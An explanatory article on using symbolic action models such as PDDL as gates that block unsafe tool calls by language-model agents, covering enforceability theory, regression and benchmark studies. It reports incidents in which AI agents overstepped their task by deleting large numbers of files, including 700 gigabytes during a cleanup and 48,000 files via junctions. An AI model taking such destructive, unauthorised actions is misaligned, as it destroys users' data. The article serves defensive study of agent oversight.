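# Can symbolic action models give enforceable safety constraints for language model agents?

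## What a symbolic action model is and what enforcing it means

A symbolic action model describes what an agent can do by listing, for each action, what must be true beforehand and what the action changes. Researchers in automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, have written such models since about 1970 so that a program could search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal from a starting situation. Recently, people who build agents on large language models have begun using them to block harmful actions. An agent that can delete files, cancel bookings or move money will sometimes do so when it should not, and neither training nor instructions can rule this out. A separate program can check each proposed action against a symbolic model and block the harmful ones, whatever text the language model has produced. How much protection this guarantees depends on how accurately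 the symbolic model describes the agent's environment.

### Where a check can stand

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when software around it treats some of that text as requests. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, describes the usual loop. A developer supplies a list of tools, each with a format for its arguments. When the model calls a tool, its output contains a structured block with the tool's name and arguments. No file or database has changed yet, because the model "never runs anything on its own." The developer's application reads the block, runs the operation and sends the result back with the next request. The model then continues, perhaps with another call, until it gives a final answer or stops for some other reason.

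A gate is a program outside the language model that allows or blocks each proposed tool call before it runs. Gates are already commercial products. The service described in AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* intercepts every request an agent sends through Amazon's gateway and evaluates it against written policies. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run a user's own script (a "hook") before each tool call, and the script can deny the call. Because such a gate is ordinary code, a misleading web page or muddled reasoning can change what the language model proposes without changing the rule that the proposal has to pass.

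A sample hook in Anthropic's documentation shows how little a gate can do if it looks only at the request. The script denies any shell command containing `rm -rf`, which on Unix-like systems deletes a directory and everything in it without asking for confirmation. So it blocks `rm -rf /tmp/build`, although a build directory under `/tmp` is usually disposable. For `rm file.txt` it returns no decision, and the call goes on to the ordinary permission checks, even if that file is the only copy of someone's thesis. Whether a deletion does harm depends on whether a copy exists elsewhere, and a gate can take this into account only if it holds some record of the facts.

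### Predicates, states and one action in PDDL

Suppose an agent is told to free disk space. *AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn* (Habbe, 2026) reports a case where this task went wrong, in which a developer wanted junk cleared off a computer and the AI assistant deleted 700 gigabytes. A symbolic action model describes the world with predicates, which are named facts that can be true or false. Here, `on_disk(f)` means "file f is on the disk" and `backed_up(f)` means "a backup of f exists". A state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. An action has preconditions, which the state must satisfy beforehand, and effects, which are the facts the action makes true or false.

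The scheme comes from Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, a problem solver for a robot that had to navigate and rearrange objects. In 1998 the committee of a planning competition, Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, published a common notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language, so that researchers could share problems and compare planners on them. In PDDL the delete action looks like this:

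```
(:action delete
  :parameters (?f - file)
  :precondition (and (on_disk ?f) (backed_up ?f))
  :effect (not (on_disk ?f)))
```

The question mark signals a variable, so these four lines cover every file at once. Their meaning fits into a little set theory, which *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states compactly. Write pre⁺ for the facts that must be true beforehand and pre⁻ for those that must be false; write eff⁺ for the facts that the action makes true and eff⁻ for those it makes false. The action is executable in a state s if pre⁺ ⊆ s and pre⁻ ∩ s = ∅, and the state afterwards is

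s′ = (s − eff⁻) ∪ eff⁺.

For `delete(f)`, pre⁺ is {`on_disk(f)`, `backed_up(f)`}, eff⁻ is {`on_disk(f)`}, and the other two sets are empty.

Two conventions in the manual by Ghallab and colleagues matter for safety. The first is that facts not mentioned in an action's effects stay as they were. This is a practical answer to the frame problem, the difficulty of stating everything that an action leaves unchanged. For example, `backed_up(f)` remains true after f is deleted from the disk, which is correct as long as the backup is stored elsewhere. The second is that a fact not declared true at the start counts as false, unless the model's author opts out. With the action as written, a gate therefore blocks the deletion of a file whose backup status nobody has recorded. If the condition had been written as `(not (only_copy ?f))`, which means nearly the same thing in English, the gate would have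 allowed the deletion, because nobody had recorded that the file was the only copy.

### Two kinds of precondition

The two conditions on `delete` are in the same field but are of different kinds. An applicability precondition must hold for the action to execute. For example, if f is not on the disk, the operating system returns an error and nothing changes. The action may still execute when a safety precondition does not hold, so the gate must refuse it. If f has no backup, the call succeeds and the file is lost.

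Planning researchers built their models to describe when an action can be carried out. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), the technical note that preceded the published STRIPS paper, calls an operator applicable in any world model from which its precondition follows. Its example is pushing an object away from a place, which requires the object and the robot to be at that place. The PDDL manual likewise presents the language as a way to express the "physics" of a domain. Read that way, the definition of `delete` above is false, because an ordinary file system will delete a file that has no backup. This makes no difference to a planner, which leaves the step out of its plans in either case. It matters a great deal for a gate, because the environment enforces only the applicability preconditions. A modeller who forgets one of those will eventually see an error message. If the modeller forgets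 a safety precondition, which only the gate enforces, the action runs and the agent gets a report of success.

Besides describing a domain's physics, PDDL allowed for safety constraints. Its manual has a separate `:safety` field, illustrated by a software robot that must not delete files with no backup on tape. A plan could break the constraint midway as long as the constraint held again at the end. This falls short of a gate, which would have to block the deletion of a file's only copy before it happened. According to ICAPS's *PDDL papers*, the planning conference's list of the language's versions, the 2000 competition used a subset of PDDL that left out features unused in 1998, including safety constraints, and every later version extends that subset. Constraints on the whole course of a plan came back in PDDL 3.0, for the 2006 competition, expressed in temporal logic.

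Work on language model agents does not always distinguish the two kinds. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) puts a symbolic gate of about 250 lines of Python in front of simulated household agents and calls it a runtime safety monitor. The gate's rules are applicability preconditions. For instance, the agent must have found an object and have its hands free before picking it up, and a container must be open before anything goes in. The gate raised the share of steps that the simulator accepted by up to 0.11 and took 0.008 milliseconds per plan. Since the gate does not receive the simulator's verdicts, the gain is decent evidence that the rules match the simulator. It is not evidence about harm, because a harmful step that can be executed, such as deleting the only copy of a thesis, would also count as a success.

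*ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) keeps risk out of the preconditions. A tool is executable as soon as its required inputs are available. A separate, optional field records its risk level, which can add a penalty when the software chooses between sequences of tools. A delete tool would become executable once the agent had the file's identifier, and a high risk score would make the software less likely to choose it, but would not forbid it. This separation is clearest in *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), where each tool has a contract on its own inputs and outputs (a payment tool might need a positive amount and a valid payment method), and policy rules are a separate set of formulas about the sequence of calls. One such rule lets an airline agent cancel a reservation only after a check on the same reservation has confirmed that the passenger has flown none of its flights.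 A monitor tests both the contract and the policy rules before each call.

The interfaces through which agents commonly receive their tools supply neither kind of precondition, so somebody has to write or generate the action model and then vouch for it. According to a post by the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, which maintains a standard for connecting language models to tools, a tool description can currently give four yes-or-no hints about the tool's behaviour: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe and whether it reaches outside systems. A `delete_file` tool can carry the destructive hint, and the user's software can respond with a confirmation dialog, but no hint can express that the deletion is acceptable if a backup exists. The post also warns that the hints are not enforcement, since a server can declare a tool read-only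 and delete files anyway.

### The gate at work on two files

Suppose the disk holds `film.mov`, which has a backup, and `thesis.doc`, which has none. To free up space, the agent proposes three calls in a row.

| Proposed call | State before the call | Gate's decision | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| `delete(film.mov)` | `on_disk(film.mov)`, `backed_up(film.mov)`, `on_disk(thesis.doc)` | allow | `backed_up(film.mov)`, `on_disk(thesis.doc)` |
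| `delete(thesis.doc)` | `backed_up(film.mov)`, `on_disk(thesis.doc)` | block: `backed_up(thesis.doc)` is missing | unchanged |
| `delete(film.mov)` | `backed_up(film.mov)`, `on_disk(thesis.doc)` | block, or let it fail | unchanged |

The third call breaks only an applicability precondition, so blocking it makes no difference to safety. It only saves a pointless attempt, since the call would otherwise produce a "file not found" error. The gate exists to stop calls like the second, which would have worked without it.

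If someone now backs up `thesis.doc` and `backed_up(thesis.doc)` is added to the state, the same call passes. This dependence on state separates an action model from simpler access rules. Cedar, the language in which Amazon's customers write many of their policies, evaluates one request at a time and gives the same request the same answer regardless of what happened before (InfoQ, 2026). A newer language, Dogwood, adds conditions on the history of the session, such as an approval before a transfer. A Dogwood rule could presumably require a backup call before a deletion. This is close to requiring `backed_up(f)`, but the session history would omit a backup made last night and would still include one that somebody has since erased.

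The gate in the table checks each call using only the current state. A shield is a gate that also uses the model to look ahead and blocks actions that could later make harm unavoidable. The simple gate is enough for deletion because the harm happens in the same step that the gate checks.

### What the proof covers

A gate is sound for a rule if it never lets a violation of that rule through. A harmful action that gets through is a false allow, and a harmless action that the gate refuses is a false block. Soundness concerns only false allows. A gate that refuses every call is sound but useless, so a buyer learns little from a report of soundness without the rate of false blocks. The `rm -rf` script shows how one crude rule can produce both errors. Refusing to delete the disposable build directory is a false block, and letting the thesis be deleted is a false allow if the later permission checks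 also pass it. AWS offers automated reasoning that checks a draft policy for the corresponding faults, flagging it as overly permissive or overly restrictive before anyone enforces it.

Within the symbolic model, the gate for `delete` is sound for the rule "delete no file that lacks a backup". The gate passes `delete(f)` only in a state that contains `backed_up(f)`, so every deletion in a run of any length takes place in such a state. This proof doesn't depend on where the calls come from, so it holds whether the language model is weak, very capable, or following an attacker's instructions. That guarantee is the main attraction of the approach, and no amount of training provides a comparable one.

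But the gate's proof is about sets of symbols. The claim to test is that it applies to the world only if the model's predicates, actions and effects match the world. For the predicates, this means that whenever `backed_up(f)` is in the state, a usable copy of f must exist. This requires more than it seems to, because a copy can be out of date, corrupted or on the same failing disk, and no finite list of conditions covers every such problem (planning researchers call this the qualification problem). For the actions, it means that every operation by which the agent can destroy a file must reach the gate as a `delete` call. An agent with a shell can also destroy the contents of `thesis.doc` by moving an empty file over it, and a gate that looks only for `delete` calls would not catch this.

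The model's effects can also fail to match the real ones. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes this to junctions, which are folder entries that lead to folders stored elsewhere. In the model above, deleting one item makes one fact false. A real deletion that follows a junction can also empty the other folder. A gate that had looked up `backed_up` for the item named in the call would have allowed this, and its proof would still have been valid.

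An abstraction gap is any difference between model and environment that can change whether an action is safe. Only some inaccuracies endanger soundness. If a backup exists but the state doesn't record it, the gate refuses a harmless deletion, which wastes disk space. An error is dangerous when the state records a backup that does not exist, or when the modelled effects omit damage that the call does. A rather poor model can therefore be sound if all its errors are on the cautious side and no action bypasses the gate, but it will produce more false blocks.

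Nilsson and Fikes distinguished the operator, which the planner applies to a model, from the routine, which moves the robot. A mismatch between the two would usually have made their robot's plan fail, but in a gate it can let a harmful call pass every check. He et al. partly address this with a monitor that compares the result of each call with the tool's contract. If the two disagree, the monitor aborts the run, because the contracts are then unsound and the plan's verification cannot be trusted. The monitor can catch only discrepancies that are covered by the contract and visible in the tool's output. It also checks the result only after the call has run, so it cannot stop `delete` from removing a file.

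## Deciding which safety rules a gate can enforce

The proof for `delete` was short because the rule is easy to enforce. The harm happens in a single call, the gate can refuse that call, and one recorded fact determines whether it should. Many rules that people want an agent to follow lack one of these features. "Confirm every payment" doesn't forbid any particular call, and "never email personal data to strangers" depends on what a text means. Before writing an action model, it therefore helps to sort the rules by whether a gate can enforce them, and computer scientists have worked out much of the theory for doing so.

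### Safety, liveness and the limits of monitoring

A run is the sequence of actions an agent carries out. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Any run that violates it has a finite beginning, called a bad prefix, that already violates it, and no later action can undo the violation. "Never delete a file that lacks a backup" is a safety property, and such a deletion completes a bad prefix. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that a confirmation follows every payment. No finite run violates this property, because the next action could still supply the missing confirmation.

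*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) sets out what an execution monitor can do. The monitor watches the steps of a running program and stops the program when the next step would break the policy. Firewalls and operating system access checks work this way. A gate on tool calls usually refuses one call and lets the agent continue, but Schneider notes that allowing this milder response does not enlarge the set of enforceable policies.

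A monitor has no information about future steps or about other runs the program might have produced, so any policy it enforces must meet three conditions. First, it must be possible to judge each run on its own. Second, if a finite run violates the policy, every continuation must violate it too, because the program might stop at any moment and the monitor cannot allow a violation that later steps might correct. Third, every violation must be detectable after a finite number of steps. A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property, so execution monitors enforce only safety properties.

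Because a monitor must evaluate each run on its own, it cannot exactly enforce a rule about what information may influence an action. Suppose that a customer's medical record must not influence the emails an agent sends to her employer. Whether the record influenced an email proposing a Thursday meeting depends on what the agent would have written if the record had been different, and no single run contains that information. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule that implies the desired one, such as Schneider's two-state example, which forbids sending any message once the program has read a file. A stricter rule also blocks some messages that the desired rule would allow.

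Safety properties can be combined, however. Several monitors running side by side enforce all of their policies, so a developer can write one check per rule.

The converse of the theorem is false because there are safety properties that no monitor can enforce. "No user waits longer than 60 seconds" is a safety property, since the bad prefix is complete once a user's wait passes 60 seconds. But the passage of time completes that prefix, and a monitor cannot prevent time from passing. If the limit is on the program's own steps instead of seconds, the monitor can stop the program before it exceeds the limit.

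### Holding actions back

*Edit automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can do more than stop a program. An edit automaton can suppress an action that the program attempts and insert actions of its own, so it can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. For example, to ensure that a confirmation follows every payment, it holds each payment back until the confirmation comes, then releases both actions. If the confirmation never comes, the payment is not made.

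This works only for actions that can be delayed, and tool calls often can't be, because an agent normally receives the result of one call before it proposes the next. If the confirmation has to include a receipt number, the automaton would need to return a receipt for a payment it has not made.

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) determines which rules a gate can still enforce when actions are irreversible and the gate must decide before each one. The gate receives the actions that have taken effect so far, the proposed action, and the values of a fixed list of predicates, which the theorem assumes to be correct. Ray requires the gate to be sound for every possible sequence of proposals. It must also be transparent, meaning that if the whole sequence of proposals complies with the rule, every proposal goes through unchanged.

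Ray's Theorem 1 gives two conditions for such a gate to exist, leaving aside rules that no run can satisfy. The rule must be a safety property, and the gate must be able to recognise which finite runs are still free of violations. To recognise these runs, Ray adds counters to a register automaton, which is a finite-state machine with a few memory slots for data such as names.

One half of the proof is a straightforward construction. The gate runs the automaton alongside the agent and refuses exactly those actions that would move the automaton into a violating state. The actions it allows therefore never violate the rule, and it never refuses an action in a compliant run.

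The other half shows that a gate can enforce only safety properties. Suppose a gate enforces a rule that is not a safety property. Then some infinite run x violates the rule, even though every finite prefix of x can be extended to a compliant run. Let the agent propose the actions of x in order. At each step, the gate's inputs are the same as in some compliant run with the same prefix, where transparency requires the gate to allow the action. A deterministic gate gives the same answer to the same inputs, so it also allows the action in x. By induction it allows all of x, so it is not sound. Neither random choices nor unlimited computing power would let a gate enforce such a rule.

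The payment rule, Ray's Proposition 1, is an example. The gate has to decide on `pay` before anyone can tell whether `confirm` will follow. If it allows the payment and the agent never confirms, the money is gone and the rule is broken. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with a compliant run in which `confirm` would have come next.

The theorem rules out only the combination of soundness and transparency. A gate that refuses every payment would be sound, but a developer has better options. One is to replace the two tools with a single tool that pays and sends the confirmation in one operation. Another is to require the customer's confirmation before the payment. "No payment without prior confirmation" is a safety property, which the developer can write as an ordinary precondition on `pay`.

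### Three rules for an email and payments assistant

Ray follows an assistant that can send email and transfer money under three rules.

The simplest rule is that the assistant may send nothing after the user has revoked access. To enforce it, the gate needs to store one bit. In a symbolic action model, `revoke` would delete the fact `access_granted`, and every sending action would have that fact as a safety precondition. Because the predicate records whether the past event occurred, the gate can enforce the rule by checking the current state.

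The spending rule caps the total that can be transferred to any one recipient in a day. True-or-false facts cannot hold a running total, so the gate keeps a counter for each recipient and day. Suppose the cap is $500 and the assistant has already sent Ana $300 today. A transfer of $250 would bring the total to $550, so the gate refuses it and leaves the counter at 300. A transfer of $200 then passes. The check is exact as long as the date comes from a trusted clock. If the agent supplied the date, it could start a new day whenever it reached the cap.

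The third rule forbids emailing personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list. The gate can check the recipient as exactly as it makes the other checks, but it can't determine exactly whether the text contains personal data. For example, "the tenant in 4B is back in hospital" identifies someone without a name or a number. A classifier or a second language model has to check the text, and it will sometimes miss personal data and sometimes flag text that contains none, so the guarantee becomes statistical. The alternative is to forbid all email to unapproved recipients. A gate can check that rule exactly, and enforcing it also enforces the original rule, but it blocks every harmless message to those recipients too.

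### Rules with counters

A gate can easily enforce a rule with counters by updating a few numbers and comparing them, but analysing the rule beforehand can be impossible. Anyone writing a set of rules would at least want to know whether each rule can ever block anything, since a rule that never does probably contains a mistake.

Ray proves that no program can decide in general whether a rule will ever fire if rules may use two counters that can be raised, lowered and tested for zero. The proof uses counter machines, simple computers whose entire memory consists of two such counters. A classic result shows that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary counter machine halts. Ray translates each machine into a rule set that imitates it step by step and reaches a violation exactly when the machine halts. A tool that could tell whether the rule ever fires could therefore decide whether any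 counter machine halts.

The question becomes decidable under three restrictions. Counters may only rise, each comparison is between one counter and a fixed number, and a counter that belongs to one recipient may depend only on actions naming that recipient. The analysis is then finite, because all values over a cap can be treated as the same and, since recipients do not affect one another, only one needs to be examined. The remaining problem is in PSPACE, so the memory needed grows only polynomially with the size of the rule set, although the running time may still be long. Common rules such as spending caps, quotas, revocation and "log in before you read" satisfy all three restrictions. A cap on transfers minus refunds does not, because its total can fall. A gate could still enforce such a cap, but Ray's method for analyzing rules would not cover it.

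### Turning a duty into a condition on finishing

A rule might require a programming agent to read each file back after writing it, to catch truncated writes. Over an endless run this is a liveness property, but agents work in episodes that end. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of methods for specifying and enforcing agents' rules, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) define a plan as a finite sequence and evaluate it with a temporal logic for finite runs. In such a logic, "eventually" means "before the end of the run".

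Suppose the agent must call a tool named `done` to hand in its work at the end of an episode. In the action model, `write(f)` makes `unread(f)` true, `read(f)` makes it false, and `done` has the safety precondition that no file is unread. The rule "Never call `done` while a written file is unread" is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it exactly by refusing the call to `done`whenever the precondition is false.

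Even so, the gate cannot make the agent read the file. The agent may run out of steps, crash, or wait for a user's answer that never comes, leaving the file unread without having made the forbidden call. Schneider describes the same limit in an electronic commerce example, where a monitor forbids a seller who has been paid to do anything except deliver the service, but the seller can still stop altogether.

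So the gate guarantees only that work marked as finished has no unread files. This is useful if the surrounding software treats every other ending as a failure. Some systems keep a list of open duties and remind the agent of them, but the agent can ignore a reminder. When a duty takes no judgement, it seems better to have code do it instead of the agent. For example, the code behind `write` can read the file back and compare the two versions.

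### How many rules people actually write in enforceable form

The theory determines which form a rule needs for a gate to enforce it, but how often rules have that form is an empirical question. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far. It uses published benchmarks for agent safety and security as a proxy for what the field expects of agents. A search of preprints from January 2022 to March 2026 returned 413 papers after keyword exclusions. GPT-5-nano (August 2025), whose judgments had closely matched a human's on a sample of 100, removed 112 papers that proposed no benchmark. The researchers inspected the rest by hand and kept 80 benchmarks.

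Of these, 49 give the agent no safety rules. AgentHarm, for example, expects an agent to refuse to forge a passport but never tells it that safety comes before obedience. Another 19 state only goals, such as not fulfilling "anything unsafe", without defining "unsafe". These two groups make up 85% of the sample. Five benchmarks state rules that someone could check against a record of the agent's actions, two do so only for particular tasks, and five papers are unclear.

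Five of the 25 benchmarks for domain-specific agents state verifiable general rules. A domain-specific agent, such as an airline's booking assistant, does one kind of job with a short list of tools. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents, which may have a shell, a browser and open-ended tasks, states any. Hong and colleagues conclude that a narrow job makes it feasible to list the rules in advance, and that general-purpose agents remain too risky for many companies. The counts are consistent with that view but don't establish it, because most of the domain-specific benchmarks have no such rules either. General-purpose agents can also have clear rules, such as "Never delete a file that lacks a backup", but enforcing that one is hard because it requires recognising every shell command that deletes a file.

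In the second part of the study, the researchers went through three sets of rules sentence by sentence. τ²-Bench tests an airline's customer service agent, and CAR-bench tests an in-car voice assistant. Both come with written policies. MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for medical records, has no policy, so the researchers had language models generate one. GPT-5.2 (December 2025) wrote 50 requirements, and another 38 came from a sample of the 5,138 candidates that an automated hazard analysis produced with GPT-5 (August 2025). The researchers set aside sentences that only give information or that no agent behaviour could fulfil, then asked whether ordinary program code could enforce each remaining requirement.

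| Benchmark | Sentences or generated rules | Requirements on the agent | Enforceable by code | Enforceable by checking a call's arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (airline) | 120 | 51 | 42 | 34 |
| CAR-bench (car) | 18 | 18 | 17 | 11 |
| MedAgentBench (medical records) | 88 | 57 | 34 | 16 |
| All three | 226 | 126 | 93 | 61 |

By this count, 74% of the requirements are enforceable. The last column counts those that can be enforced just by testing a call against stored data, for instance to check that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. That column comes from the study's first version, *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents*. Most of the other enforceable requirements need a fixed format for the model's output, a confirmation dialog that the software controls, or a prewritten message. These simple checks cover 95% of the enforceable requirements. Only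 five, all in the medical set, need temporal logic or tracking of where information flows.

The 74% covers only rules from benchmarks chosen because their rules were already precise, plus one set that a model wrote on request in verifiable form. It does not cover the expectations that 85% of benchmarks leave vague. A simple check can also depend on knowledge that is hard to get. The researchers left out ten of the 34 enforceable medical requirements because those needed a medical expert, for example to list the right dosage units for each drug.

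The requirements that code could not enforce fall into four groups. Some require a tone or manner, such as neutrality in a medical assistant. Some forbid the agent from making up information. Some set the order of the conversation, such as asking for the traveller's details before the trip's. The rest depend on common sense, like the airline's rule against offering compensation "unless the user explicitly asks for it". The first three groups mostly concern what the agent writes to the user, whereas the gate acts on tool calls. In the last group, a tool call completes the violation, but the gate has no reliable predicate for "the user has asked".

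Rewording a rule can help make it enforceable. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the user's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A gate can enforce this perfectly, but a customer who writes "I'd like some money back for the delay" would get nothing until someone told them to reply with that exact word. The conformance figure would still be excellent, because it measures only whether the agent follows the rule as written.

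### Agents with and without the checks

In the third part, Hong and colleagues ran agents on the same benchmarks with the checks either blocking violations or only recording them. The agent's instructions always included the full policy, and a language model played the user. The agents used GPT-4o (May 2024) or GPT-5.

| Benchmark and model | Tasks | Runs with a violation, no checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
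|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | 50 | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | 50 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 100 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 300 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| MedAgentBench, manipulative users, GPT-5 | 50 | 62% | not measured | not measured |

With the checks on, violations fell to zero everywhere, as they had to, because the same code defines and blocks them. CAR-bench's own policy score is more independent evidence, though it relies partly on a language model as judge, and it rose from 0.83 to 0.97. The violation rates without checks come from models that newer ones have overtaken, and the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5 suggests that the rates are lower today, but the case for the gate does not depend on them.

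To check ownership, the researchers added a user ID argument to the cancellation tool, which the language model fills in. On its own, this check would let an agent cancel a ticket for someone other than its owner by looking up the owner's ID and entering it. The comparison is exact, but it protects the owner only if the ID comes from a login that the agent cannot alter.

More surprisingly, the checks did not reduce the number of completed tasks. The gains were statistically significant on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench but not on τ²-Bench, where GPT-5 gained only a single task. In another version of MedAgentBench, the agent composed its own web requests instead of using eight named tools. Violations were more common there (39%), but the agent completed 64% of tasks, so the gain from the checks over that version was not significant either. The safest conclusion is that the checks are unlikely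 to cause a large drop in completed tasks on these benchmarks. Hong and colleagues offer a plausible explanation from the records of the runs: a refusal came with a message naming the broken requirement, and the agent often used it to find an acceptable way to finish.

Dantas and colleagues report less encouraging results from a study on τ-Bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. Runtime checks stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents then tried other unsafe routes, and in most settings they completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and without a violation. Dantas and colleagues caution that this finding comes from one study and needs replication, but it is a reason not to assume that the gains Hong and colleagues saw will carry over to other agents and rule sets.

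### Sorting five rules

Four questions are enough to sort most rules:

1. Does a single run show whether the agent broke the rule? If not, look for a stricter rule that a single run can break.
2. Does some event complete the violation, whatever happens afterwards? If not, the rule is a duty. Attach it to a final call such as `done`, or let the software perform it.
3. Can the gate refuse that event? If not, software can raise an alarm, but the gate cannot prevent the violation.
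4. Can the gate compute the answer from the call, its own records and trusted data? If not, choose between a fallible judge and a stricter rule.

An airline's refund assistant might have five rules. The rule "One passenger's data must not influence what the agent tells another" fails at question 1. A filter on the lookup tool can enforce the stricter rule that other passengers' records must never reach the agent.

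The rule "Inform the customer of every cancellation" fails question 2 because the agent could always send the message later. The software can instead display a prewritten summary whenever `cancel_ticket` succeeds.

The rule "Pay every approved refund within seven days" fails question 3 because it is broken when the deadline passes, without any action that a gate could block. A scheduled job that pays outstanding refunds on the sixth day would work better than a gate.

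The rule "Waive the change fee only in a genuine medical emergency" reaches question 4. A language model could assess the customer's story, but it would sometimes be wrong. Alternatively, a staff member could examine the case and set an `emergency_confirmed` flag, which the gate requires before allowing a waiver. The gate can enforce that requirement exactly, but the staff member remains responsible for judging whether the emergency was genuine.

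"Refunds above $50 need a supervisor's approval" passes all four questions. The amount is in the call, and the approval is in a record that the agent cannot write to. But an agent can refund $80 without approval by issuing two refunds of $40, because a gate that checks each call separately will allow both. If the airline means to limit the total, the rule has to include that limit, and the gate needs a running total for each customer.

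## Deriving preconditions from a safety rule

The rule about refunds above $50 restricts a specific action, so a developer can attach it directly to the refund tool. Many rules specify only an outcome, such as "No irreplaceable file is lost." A gate can only block tool calls, so someone has to work out when a call to each tool, such as `delete`, would break the rule. Planning researchers have a mechanical method for this called regression, which takes a rule and an action's effects and computes what must be true before the action for the rule to hold after it. The gate can then check that condition as a safety precondition.

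### Working backwards from the rule

A file is lost when it is neither on the disk nor backed up. So the rule C for a file f is

C = `on_disk(f)` ∨ `backed_up(f)`,

where ∨ means "or". (Below, ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not".)

Regression rests on a simple observation, which Helmert and Röger (2025), in *Planning and Optimization C4. General Regression*, turn into a formula. A fact v is true after an action if the action makes it true, or if it was true already and the action doesn't make it false. Write add(v) for the condition under which the action makes v true, and del(v) for the condition under which it makes v false. Then v is true afterwards exactly when the following is true beforehand:

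add(v) ∨ (v ∧ ¬del(v)).

To regress C through an action a, replace every fact in C by this expression, and require the action's own precondition as well:

regr(C, a) = pre(a) ∧ C[v replaced by add(v) ∨ (v ∧ ¬del(v))].

Take a version of `delete(f)` with only its applicability precondition, `on_disk(f)`. Its single effect makes `on_disk(f)` false.

1. For `on_disk(f)`, add is false and del is true. The expression becomes false ∨ (`on_disk(f)` ∧ ¬true), which is false.
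2. For `backed_up(f)`, add and del are both false. The expression becomes false ∨ (`backed_up(f)` ∧ ¬false), which is `backed_up(f)`.
3. Putting both into C gives false ∨ `backed_up(f)`, which is `backed_up(f)`.
4. With the applicability precondition, the result is `on_disk(f)` ∧ `backed_up(f)`.

The `delete` action had this precondition from the start, but now it follows from the rule. The formula also separates the applicability preconditions, which are in pre(a), from the safety precondition, which is the rest of the formula.

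The benefit is greater when the agent has several tools, because the same rule yields a condition for each of them.

| Action | Effect | Safety precondition from C |
|---|---|---|
| `delete(f)` | `on_disk(f)` becomes false | `backed_up(f)` |
| `purge_backup(f)` | `backed_up(f)` becomes false | `on_disk(f)` |
| `back_up(f)` | `backed_up(f)` becomes true | none |

A developer who thought only about deletion would have let the agent delete `film.mov` from the disk and then purge its backup. With the derived conditions, the gate blocks the purge.

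Helmert and Röger prove that regr(C, a) is true in a state exactly when action a can be executed there and C holds in the resulting state. So if C holds at the start and the gate checks every call, C holds after every step. The gate also never blocks an executable call whose result would satisfy C. Computer scientists call regr(C, a) the weakest precondition because no weaker condition would be enough. Rintanen's *Regression for Classical and Nondeterministic Planning* traces the substitution to Hoare's and Dijkstra's methods for reasoning about programs.

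Checking one step at a time is enough here because refusing a call leaves the state unchanged, so C stays true. If something other than the agent can change the state, the gate may have to check more than one step ahead.

### Effects that depend on the state

Some backup programs mirror a disk. They copy every file on the disk to the backup, and they remove from the backup whatever has disappeared from the disk. What happens to a file therefore depends on the state, and PDDL expresses this with conditional effects, marked `when`:

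```
(:action mirror
  :effect (forall (?f - file)
    (and (when (on_disk ?f) (backed_up ?f))
         (when (not (on_disk ?f)) (not (backed_up ?f))))))
```

The action never changes `on_disk(f)`, so that fact regresses to itself. For `backed_up(f)`, add is `on_disk(f)` and del is ¬`on_disk(f)`, which gives

`on_disk(f)` ∨ (`backed_up(f)` ∧ ¬¬`on_disk(f)`) = `on_disk(f)`.

Both halves of C have become `on_disk(f)`, so the safety precondition of `mirror` is that every file is on the disk. Few people would think of giving a backup tool a safety precondition, but `mirror` needs one. After the agent deletes the backed-up file `film.mov` with the gate's permission, the gate must refuse to run `mirror`, which would erase the only remaining copy.

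With conditional effects, a badly written action can make the same fact both true and false. The set formula for STRIPS actions and Helmert and Röger's formula both treat the fact as true afterward, so a file whose backup the action both creates and removes would count as backed up. Rintanen treats such an action as not executable and adds a conjunct to the regression formula to rule out the conflict. This is the more cautious choice for a gate, since the conflict probably means the action's description is wrong.

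Rintanen also covers actions with several possible outcomes. C must hold after every outcome, so one regresses C through each outcome separately and joins the results with "and". Suppose `move_to_cloud(f)` removes a file from the disk whether the upload succeeds or fails. The successful outcome requires nothing, but the failed one requires `backed_up(f)`, so the action requires a backup that already exists. A gate built this way would require the earlier backup even if only one upload in a billion failed, because the rule ignores the probability of each outcome.

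### An agent that frees disk space

Weld and Etzioni (1994) applied these ideas to the safety of software agents in *The First Law of Robotics*. The title refers to a rule in Isaac Asimov's science fiction that forbids a robot to harm a human and takes priority over human orders. In one example, a "softbot" (software robot) told to bring disk use below 90% succeeds by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX documents that it has not copied to tape. The PDDL manual later used nearly the same example for its `:safety` field.

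Weld and Etzioni considered other ways to make such an agent safe. A utility function could score every outcome, but the agent would then have to find the best plan instead of an acceptable one, which in the worst case means examining every plan. An agent could prove in a general temporal logic that each action was harmless, but that takes too much computation. Engineers could build safe reactions into an agent that doesn't plan, but they would have to redo the work for each goal and each user's idea of harm. So Weld and Etzioni chose a more limited language for writing constraints that a planner could check quickly.

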